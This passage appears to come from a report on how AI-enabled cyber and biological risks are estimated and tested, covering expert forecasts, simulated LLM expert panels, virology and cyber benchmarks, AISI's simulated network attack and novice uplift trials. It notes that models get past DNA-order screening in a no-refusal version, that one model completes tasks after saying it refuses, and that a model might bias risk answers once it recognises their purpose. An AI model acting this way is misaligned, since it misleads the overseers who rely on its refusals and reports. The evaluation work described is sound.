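For seven of the nine scenarios, the risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher again with a hypothetical system that could do every task in the two benchmarks the team used. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure the team had supplied for attacks without it.

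In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the risk appeared to fall. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, which lowers the expected value even when the best guess goes up. For some quantities the team used a distribution whose average is:

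(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the original best guess is 2 attacks a year, with a range from 1 to 20, which gives an average of 4.8. If a simulated expert's best guess is then 3 attacks, with a range from 2 to 5, the average is only 3.2. The best guess has risen by half, but the average has fallen by a third because the new range leaves out the rare years with many attacks. A reader who saw only the final dollar figure might conclude that AI makes companies safer.

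The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and its description of current AI is out of date. The best systems it considered had solved 55% of the puzzles in Cybench and 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. OpenAI has since judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The estimates for a system that can do every benchmark task are therefore probably more useful now, but they are the most uncertain.

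### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

Biosecurity planners have far fewer past attacks to work from. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They skipped the chain of steps and asked directly how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people.

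The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and assuming several other capabilities had a similar effect. Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from 300 deaths a year to 1,500.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, if developers also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the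 efficacy of safeguards* also includes keeping the weights of leading models private among these measures, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply if attackers can download an equally capable model.

A conditional forecast reflects the capability named in the condition and anything else the forecaster infers from it. A forecaster who learns that AI has matched the virologists may also expect it to be better at planning and at finding suppliers, and those abilities could account for some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%.

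The two figures are also consistent only if forecasters thought the capability was unlikely. If a forecaster had given it more than a 20% chance, the 1.5% risk in that case would by itself have pushed the overall risk above 0.3%. Most participants did think it was unlikely and expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

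Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk of around 1.5%. But when the institute asked a different panel a similar question later that year, the median was again 0.3%. The new panel may have doubted that the virology test mattered much, or may not have known the result. Either way, a planner shouldn't use the 1.5% to convert a test score into a level of risk.

The medians also hide how much respondents disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Two regulators using the same decision rule could reach opposite conclusions if one believed the first group and the other believed the second.

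### Comparing forecasts with a laboratory trial

Forecasters can't check their predictions for 2028 until that year ends, and even then one year will reveal little about a risk of 0.3%. The institute got a faster check from a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, either with the internet alone or with AI as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 people predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

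| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had 153 participants, so about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. With numbers this small, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it does contradict the median forecast, which implied about 20 successes among the people with AI.

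The virologists' estimates were the furthest off, perhaps because specialists forget where beginners fail. The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. But this ranking comes from one trial and a few dozen people, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This evidence is too weak to justify replacing domain experts with superforecasters, and a panel could sensibly include both.

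Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, so this small change suggests that most of them thought the risk depended mainly on other things.

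The forecasters' answers about future trials support the same conclusion. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before. Novices would succeed five times as often with AI, but the risk would be only a little over twice as high. This could happen if a third of the original risk came from novices and only that part grew fivefold, which would make the total 2.3 times as large. The rest could come from laboratory accidents and from experts who don't need the help. The forecasters didn't expect such a large effect soon, though. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

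In the institute's two studies, experts erred in opposite directions. The first panel expected AI to match virologists on a test later than it did, and the second expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Someone who made both mistakes could still reach a reasonable estimate of risk by luck. Experts seem to understand least how test scores relate to results in the laboratory, and a planner who has only a test score has to rely on that relation.

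### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) cite an estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and a leading model can change a lot in that time. They tested panels in which one language model plays five experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and another model acts as the mediator.

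The researchers first checked the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the average of the other systems' scores. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise. The estimates therefore relied on prior knowledge of the systems, as a good expert's would.

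Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by about 17. The Claude panel gave higher figures than either human group. In SaferAI's December study, however, the simulated experts were more cautious than the humans. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Whoever chooses the language model could therefore influence the result without changing the evidence.

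The five simulated experts are also less independent than they appear. On one set of questions, first estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the mediated discussion. Estimates from the same character played by different models differed by more than 4 points both before and after the discussion. Agreement among five characters is therefore weak evidence, and planners who use such panels should run them on several models and report each model's results separately.

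Simulated panels are easy to rerun, which helps to find badly written questions. In one case, the briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay, and that the average payment among those victims is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the simulated experts' written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again. A team could test a draft questionnaire this way before taking up human experts' time.

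Replacing the human panel with AI models is harder to justify. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is quite different from predicting what criminals will do, so success at the first is limited evidence of success at the second. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the models estimating the risk are the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might even bias its answers. Using an older model from a different developer would reduce that concern, though the two models may share much of their training text.

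### Can anyone check the estimates?

Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but nobody can do the same for a forecast of AI-enabled pandemics, and waiting for enough cases would defeat the purpose of the forecast. The chance of going 30 years without such a pandemic would be 64% if the true risk were 1.5% a year, and 91% if it were 0.3%. Thirty years without one would therefore do little to show which estimate is right.

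Cyberattacks are common enough to offer a better check. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses don't change, analysts know they need to explain the mismatch. But victims often conceal attacks, attackers rarely publicise their failures, and databases of software flaws seldom record whether AI helped to find them. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to know what they could have done without it.

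A developer can use sensitivity analysis without knowing the outcome. If the developer would restrict a model under both Group A's and Group B's figures from the SaferAI pilot, it can act without deciding which group is right. If the decision depends on which figure is correct, the developer knows what to test next.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models could give estimates of yearly damage that differ by a factor of ten and still both predict that screening DNA orders would help more than another round of filter training. That shared ranking is enough to choose where to spend money, but a release decision also depends on the size of the risk.

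Planners can also ask every panel some questions that will be answered within months, such as the result of a trial already under way. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its respondents on twelve such questions about the laboratory trial. The most accurate fifth had put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Their accuracy is a reason to give their estimate somewhat more weight, but people who correctly predict how novices will perform in a laboratory over eight weeks may still be wrong about epidemics.

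## Which kind of test fits the claim?

Experts struggle to turn test scores into estimates of harm, partly because some tests cover much more of a harm scenario than others. A question about a failed experiment covers a single moment, while a simulated network can cover most of a cyberattack. Before choosing a test, planners should write down the claim they want it to support, such as "this model can't get a novice past the bottleneck step".

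The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, describes three types of assessment. In a relative assessment, a developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model is broadly weaker, it is probably safe enough too. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test whether the model has the bottleneck capability. In a threat simulation, they run a large part of the scenario from start to finish.

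A relative assessment takes the least work, but it depends on the earlier judgement being right. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other open models. Beam came first on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, scoring 61% against the runner-up's 60.7%. Reflection AI concluded, partly from such comparisons, that Beam's contribution to biological risk was immaterial. The scores suggest that Beam adds little to what people could already download, but they can't show that it is safe, because the other twelve models may be dangerous too.

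Evaluators can use four instruments that don't need a group of trial participants.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it leaves out | Cost and time | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and troubleshooting on fixed problems | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Slow to write, then quick and cheap to run | A low score can help rule a capability out; a high score only suggests that it is present |
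| Open-ended probing by experts | The quality of help over a whole conversation, including on problems nobody listed | Whatever the experts don't think to try | Days of specialists' time for every model | Can reveal dangerous help, but can't rule it out |
| Single agent task | Whether the model can complete one step with software tools | The steps before and after, and any physical work | Harder to build than questions, but easy to repeat | Success establishes that step; repeated failure helps rule out a scenario that depends on it |
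| Simulated environment | Whether the model can link many steps | Anything the builders left out, often including defenders | The most expensive to build, with large computing budgets | Success establishes the capability under those conditions; failure is fairly strong evidence against it, for that version and budget |

A low score can rule out a capability only if the harm requires the tested skill and the evaluators got the model's best performance. Refusals can give a capable model a low score. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports a test on which human experts score about 20% and the company's released models score about 0% because they always refuse. A high score does not establish that a model could cause the harm unless the tested skill is enough by itself, which is almost never true of a question set.

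### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is among the three most common public tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Each question presents a laboratory problem, often with a picture, and the person or model answering has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the group recruited virologists to write the test. They had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded a small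 amount of virology it considered too hazardous. This made the test safer to use, but evaluators have to infer how well a model would do on the most dangerous material.

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions in the areas they said they knew best, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025, and it beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

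The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is harsh. Each multiple-choice question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a virologist judges 74% of statements correctly and the mistakes are independent. The virologist would then get only 22% of five-statement questions right, while someone who judged 85% of statements correctly would get 44%. So a model can double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage in knowledge.

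The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert with a defensible minority view is marked wrong. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training text contains the views of the whole field. It also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key, and the models may be right on those.

Scores have kept rising. SecureBio reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54% without OpenAI's harness, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In November, Reflection AI published results from the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.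 These scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test, but anyone can now download a model that beats the expert average on the text questions.

These results don't show that a novice could act on the answers. Each question was written by a virologist who knew which details mattered. A novice has to notice that something is wrong and may leave out the detail that explains it. The multiple-choice format also supplies the possible answers. Even with the right advice, the novice has to do the work by hand. Suppose a novice describes a problem well enough 40% of the time, the model answers correctly 54% of the time, and the novice carries out good advice properly 30% of the time. The novice gets past the problem about 6% of the time, and a model that always answered correctly would raise that only to 12%.

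SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials and AI models can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which people are most likely to fail without experienced help. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warns that public AI systems could turn amateurs into capable attackers. The scores are a good reason to investigate that possibility, but they support only a narrower claim, that someone who can describe a virology problem clearly can get advice at least as good as a typical specialist's. In the laboratory trial with novices, access to AI made no significant difference, although the participants used models from mid-2025.

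### What makes a human baseline fair

"Better than experts" can mean better than the average expert, the best expert, or a group of experts working together. OpenAI adapted 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their median score as 42% and calls 54% the "consensus" expert baseline, but OpenAI's paper on worst-case risks describes 54% as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. A model that scored 48% would beat the median expert but fall short of the 54% figure.

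A baseline can also change with the set of questions. The same model card gives an average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, while the worst-case paper gives 22% for the multiple-choice virology test. A model that scored 35% would be below the human baseline on the first test but well above it on the second. Evaluators shouldn't apply a baseline from one version of a test to another, even when the same organisation wrote both.

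In a fair comparison, people and models answer the same questions under the same scoring rules, with comparable tools and enough time. The people need the relevant skill and a reason to try hard. The Virology Capabilities Test meets most of these conditions. The experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. Comparing their 22.1% with o3's 43.8% is slightly unfair to o3, which answered questions from every speciality, so the comparison on matched questions is better evidence.

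Some experts may answer too few questions for their scores to mean much. On SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, one expert beat GPT-5.5, but that expert answered only two questions and so could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Evaluators should report how many people took part and how many questions each one answered.

For cyber tasks, the baseline is often the time a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed people on over a third of its narrower tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for those. The baseline is therefore weakest on the longest tasks, which matter most for the latest models.

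The right comparison group also depends on the claim. An expert baseline suits the claim that a model can replace a specialist adviser, but not a claim about uplift to novices.

### Open-ended probing and single agent tasks

Open-ended probing is a form of expert red teaming. When SecureBio examined GPT-5.5, three staff members with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the pre-release versions. In one conversation, the model planned a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have learned the plan from its training text.

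Probing is much worse at showing that a danger is absent. In two of the experts' specialities, the model refused so often that the experts couldn't find the limits of its knowledge. Even without refusals, a short search can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives seriously dangerous help in one conversation out of 200, a team that holds 150 conversations has a 47% chance of never seeing it, but it would occur repeatedly across thousands of users. Evaluators should therefore use probing to find dangers and improve the harm scenario, and use other tests to estimate how often the model succeeds.

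In a single agent task, the model has software tools and one job to finish. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks, one of which is to design pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join. Every model in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* beat the median human expert on all three. A program checks the DNA design, so evaluators can repeat that task many times at little cost. But nobody orders or assembles the DNA, so a pass doesn't show that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join.

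The score also depends on how evaluators count attempts. On the DNA design task, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 scored attempts, or 82%. But it solved all ten designs at least once in three tries, so its score is 100% if a single success is enough. The 100% figure matters more for an attacker who could check each design on a computer before paying for it, while the 82% figure matters more for one who could afford only one try. Ten designs are too few to reliably predict Beam's performance on other sequences from either figure.

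Refusals can hide a capability in agent tasks too. In one SecureBio task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to get DNA designs past software that screens for dangerous orders. The launch version refused outright, while the version without refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested. The score doesn't reflect that the successful method would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

Even an explicit refusal can be misleading. GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help with a protein-design task and then completed part or all of it. Someone has to read a sample of the transcripts to find out what the model did after it refused.

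### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Single hacking tasks have a similar gap, because a real attacker has to combine many skills. To test whether AI models can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Recording partial progress matters because counting only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

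Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 attempts by the end of April. In May, AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts, luck can change the score a lot, but the version tested matters too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the disagreement about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 to people relying on results from different versions.

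A small improvement in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing all 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would succeed 98.4% of the time. Their scores on a test of single steps would barely differ, although the second model would complete twice as many attacks.

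Success also depends on how long the model can keep working. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, ten such attempts would cost $2,000, probably far less than paying experts to build the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually score higher when they have large token budgets. A run with a small budget can therefore understate the abilities of the newer models that evaluators worry about most.

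The simulation leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, and there are no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI still listed the missing defences as a limitation in July. If each step carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and stop the attack, a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. That estimate might be too low, because a model that knew about the defenders could move more quietly. AISI drew the modest conclusion that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

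Because the network has no defenders, the test should be better at ruling capabilities out than at establishing them. A model that can't take over an undefended network probably can't take over a similar one with guards. But treating a failure as a lasting limit can prove wrong within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. In May, the newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

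### Easy tests reassure only until a model passes them

A developer can keep testing for years and still lack the evidence it needs, according to an argument made in 2024. For example, a model might do well on biology exam questions. Sceptics reply that a search engine could do the same, so experts write questions that nobody can look up. When a model passes those, the sceptics point out that knowing facts is different from fixing a failed experiment. The developer then tests troubleshooting, and the model does badly, so the developer releases it. A later model passes the troubleshooting test, and the debate moves on to whether a novice could use the advice.

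At every stage, people are reassured if the model fails the test and only give it a harder one if it passes. If models improve quickly, one could become dangerous before anyone has a test that would persuade decision-makers to accept a costly restriction.

The proposed solution is to start with a test that would convince most sceptics and work backwards. In one version, non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI help and half only the internet. With 100 participants, the budgets would total $5 million, before the cost of supervision. The developer might have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. People would also have to agree beforehand whether a 5% success rate was alarming. If both groups did equally well, safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the risk.

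Later results mostly support this argument. Models outscored the average virologist on troubleshooting questions while evaluators were still arguing about what novices could do with the answers. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of AISI's narrower cyber tasks on every attempt, even with a small token budget. AISI now expects that environments without defences will no longer be hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another.

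The argument is a less convincing reason to wait for the expensive test, since the decision rule can justify a short delay or a limited release without it. The expensive test is most useful when the alternative is a long, costly restriction that people will challenge.

### From cheap screening to costly confirmation

The Frontier Model Forum suggests moving from relative assessments to bottleneck assessments and then to threat simulations, though developers may run them in parallel. With the instruments above, the sequence could look like this:

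1. **Screen the model.** Run question sets and short agent tasks during training and again near the end, on a version that doesn't refuse. Clear the model only if it scores well below one that the developer has good reason to consider safe.
2. **Look for surprises.** Have specialists probe the model for several days. The Forum points out that a new ability, such as a new way to assist with laboratory work, may need thorough testing even in a model with modest general scores.
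3. **Test the bottleneck.** Use repeated agent tasks, with tools and budgets that match the attacker in the harm scenario.
4. **Simulate the scenario.** Link the steps together, and include defenders if the claim concerns defended targets.
5. **Run a trial with people** if the claim is about what people could do with the model's help.

If any stage gives a worrying result, the developer should keep precautions in place until a later one resolves it.

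If only models flagged by a cheap screen go on to expensive testing, the screen must miss very few dangerous models. In the worked example with L = 100, a clean result could justify release only if testing detected about 92% of dangerous models. Two stages that each detect 95% will together detect only about 90% if their misses are independent. If the screen detects 99%, the total rises to about 94%, which is enough. The developer can raise the screen's detection rate to that level by setting a low bar for flagging models and accepting many false alarms. Even if the screen flags half of all safe models, the other half won't need the expensive testing.

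Question sets can no longer show that leading models are safe in biology, because those models already outscore the experts. Their developers need the later stages of testing now, and should start building each test when models can complete only part of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps in AISI's simulated attack on average, came out in February 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in April, so an evaluator who began building a harder network when Opus 4.6 came out would have had about two months to do it.

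## When is a trial with human participants needed, and what have trials found?

A question set or a simulated network tests the model alone. What people could do with the model's help also depends on whether they ask good questions, notice wrong answers and can act on the right ones. Evaluators can test claims about this with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

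### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign participants to the groups at random. If participants could choose, keen AI users might pick the group with a model, and they might also be better at the task for other reasons. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including ones nobody thought to measure, though in a small trial one group can still be more skilled by chance.

The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI, so that the model doesn't get credit for help that anyone can find with a search engine.

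The people who assess the results shouldn't know which group produced them. Researchers can't blind the participants, who always know whether they have a chatbot, and this knowledge may affect how hard they try. Researchers also register the main outcome and the analysis before they see any results. In a trial with 20 outcomes, about one will look statistically significant by chance even if the model makes no difference, and a researcher who chose the main outcome afterwards could report that one.

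A developer needs a trial with human participants when its decision depends on what people could achieve with the model and cheaper tests can't determine that. Participants add nothing if the harm scenario involves an AI agent working alone. The task should also match the claim being tested. A desk-based trial is enough to test whether a novice could write a convincing plan, but testing a claim about laboratory work requires a laboratory.

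### The largest laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. Cell culture, cloning and virus production form the main series of steps.

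Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked in 39 four-hour sessions.

Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Seventy-six people had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results, and stopped both groups from messaging anyone for help. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't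 change the conclusions.

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, which makes tampering easy to detect. Two coordinators collected the samples and knew which group each came from, but the staff who tested and analysed them didn't. The team registered the main outcome before the trial began and the full analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew the groups. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but couldn't have known then which group would benefit.

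The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial, and one of its representatives sat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. The blinding and the published analysis code also leave little room for bias, but the connection is still relevant because the main result favours developers.

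| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| Main sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the main sequence, five with the internet alone and four with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the people with models also finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. But the team made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, so this result is only suggestive.

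Because most tasks had so few successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison does, but it is less convincing because the team chose it after seeing the results.

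The people with models were also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over. Some steps required only starting a task or requesting materials. In molecular cloning, the people with models requested materials sooner but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. The team analyzed each task separately and estimated the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

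### Why this is weak evidence that models don't help

The trial's planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the main sequence. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Their estimate for cell culture was close, but they overestimated success at cloning and virus production, expecting 58.5% and 42% of the internet group to succeed. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic.

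A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. If models had that effect, the trial would have missed it almost two times in three. If models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

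Under the earlier decision rule, such a trial gives little reassurance even if it finds no effect. In the worked example, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the developer needed to reduce that probability to below 1%. Suppose "dangerous" means that the model doubles novices' odds of success. If a trial with 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate finds no effect, the probability falls only to about 7%.

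The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066², or roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

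| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 100 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |

If 640 people took part in a trial and attended as often as Active Site's participants, they would spend about 95,000 hours in the laboratory. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay alone would be about $2.4 million.

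The developer in the worked example needs to detect about 92% of dangerous models, so even 80% power would be too little. To reach 95% power with the same test, it would need about 525 people in each group. It could cut this to about 250 by testing only for a benefit and accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm. Scientists usually accept only a 5% chance, to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, but a developer that fears missing a real effect has good reason to accept a higher one.

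Developers can also look at the confidence interval, not just whether the result was significant. For the main sequence, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be from about 2% to 17%, so the result doesn't rule out a rate of 15%, which a planner might consider dangerous.

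### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study points the other way, but is even weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, each tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

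The paper reports that after two attempts, four out of five people had succeeded with the model and three out of five without it. The second figure doesn't match the paper's description of the attempts, in which one person in the internet group succeeded on the first and one more on the second, for a total of two. Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the model and the internet.

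Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI rather than aim for statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. In their early sessions, they observed a problem that a success rate alone wouldn't have revealed. A version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a release decision depends on how much the model helps, and observing ten people, however closely, can't establish that.

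### Much larger gains at a computer

In the same month as Active Site's results, a team led by the company Scale AI and SecureBio reported far more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, which is roughly 3.5 times as high.

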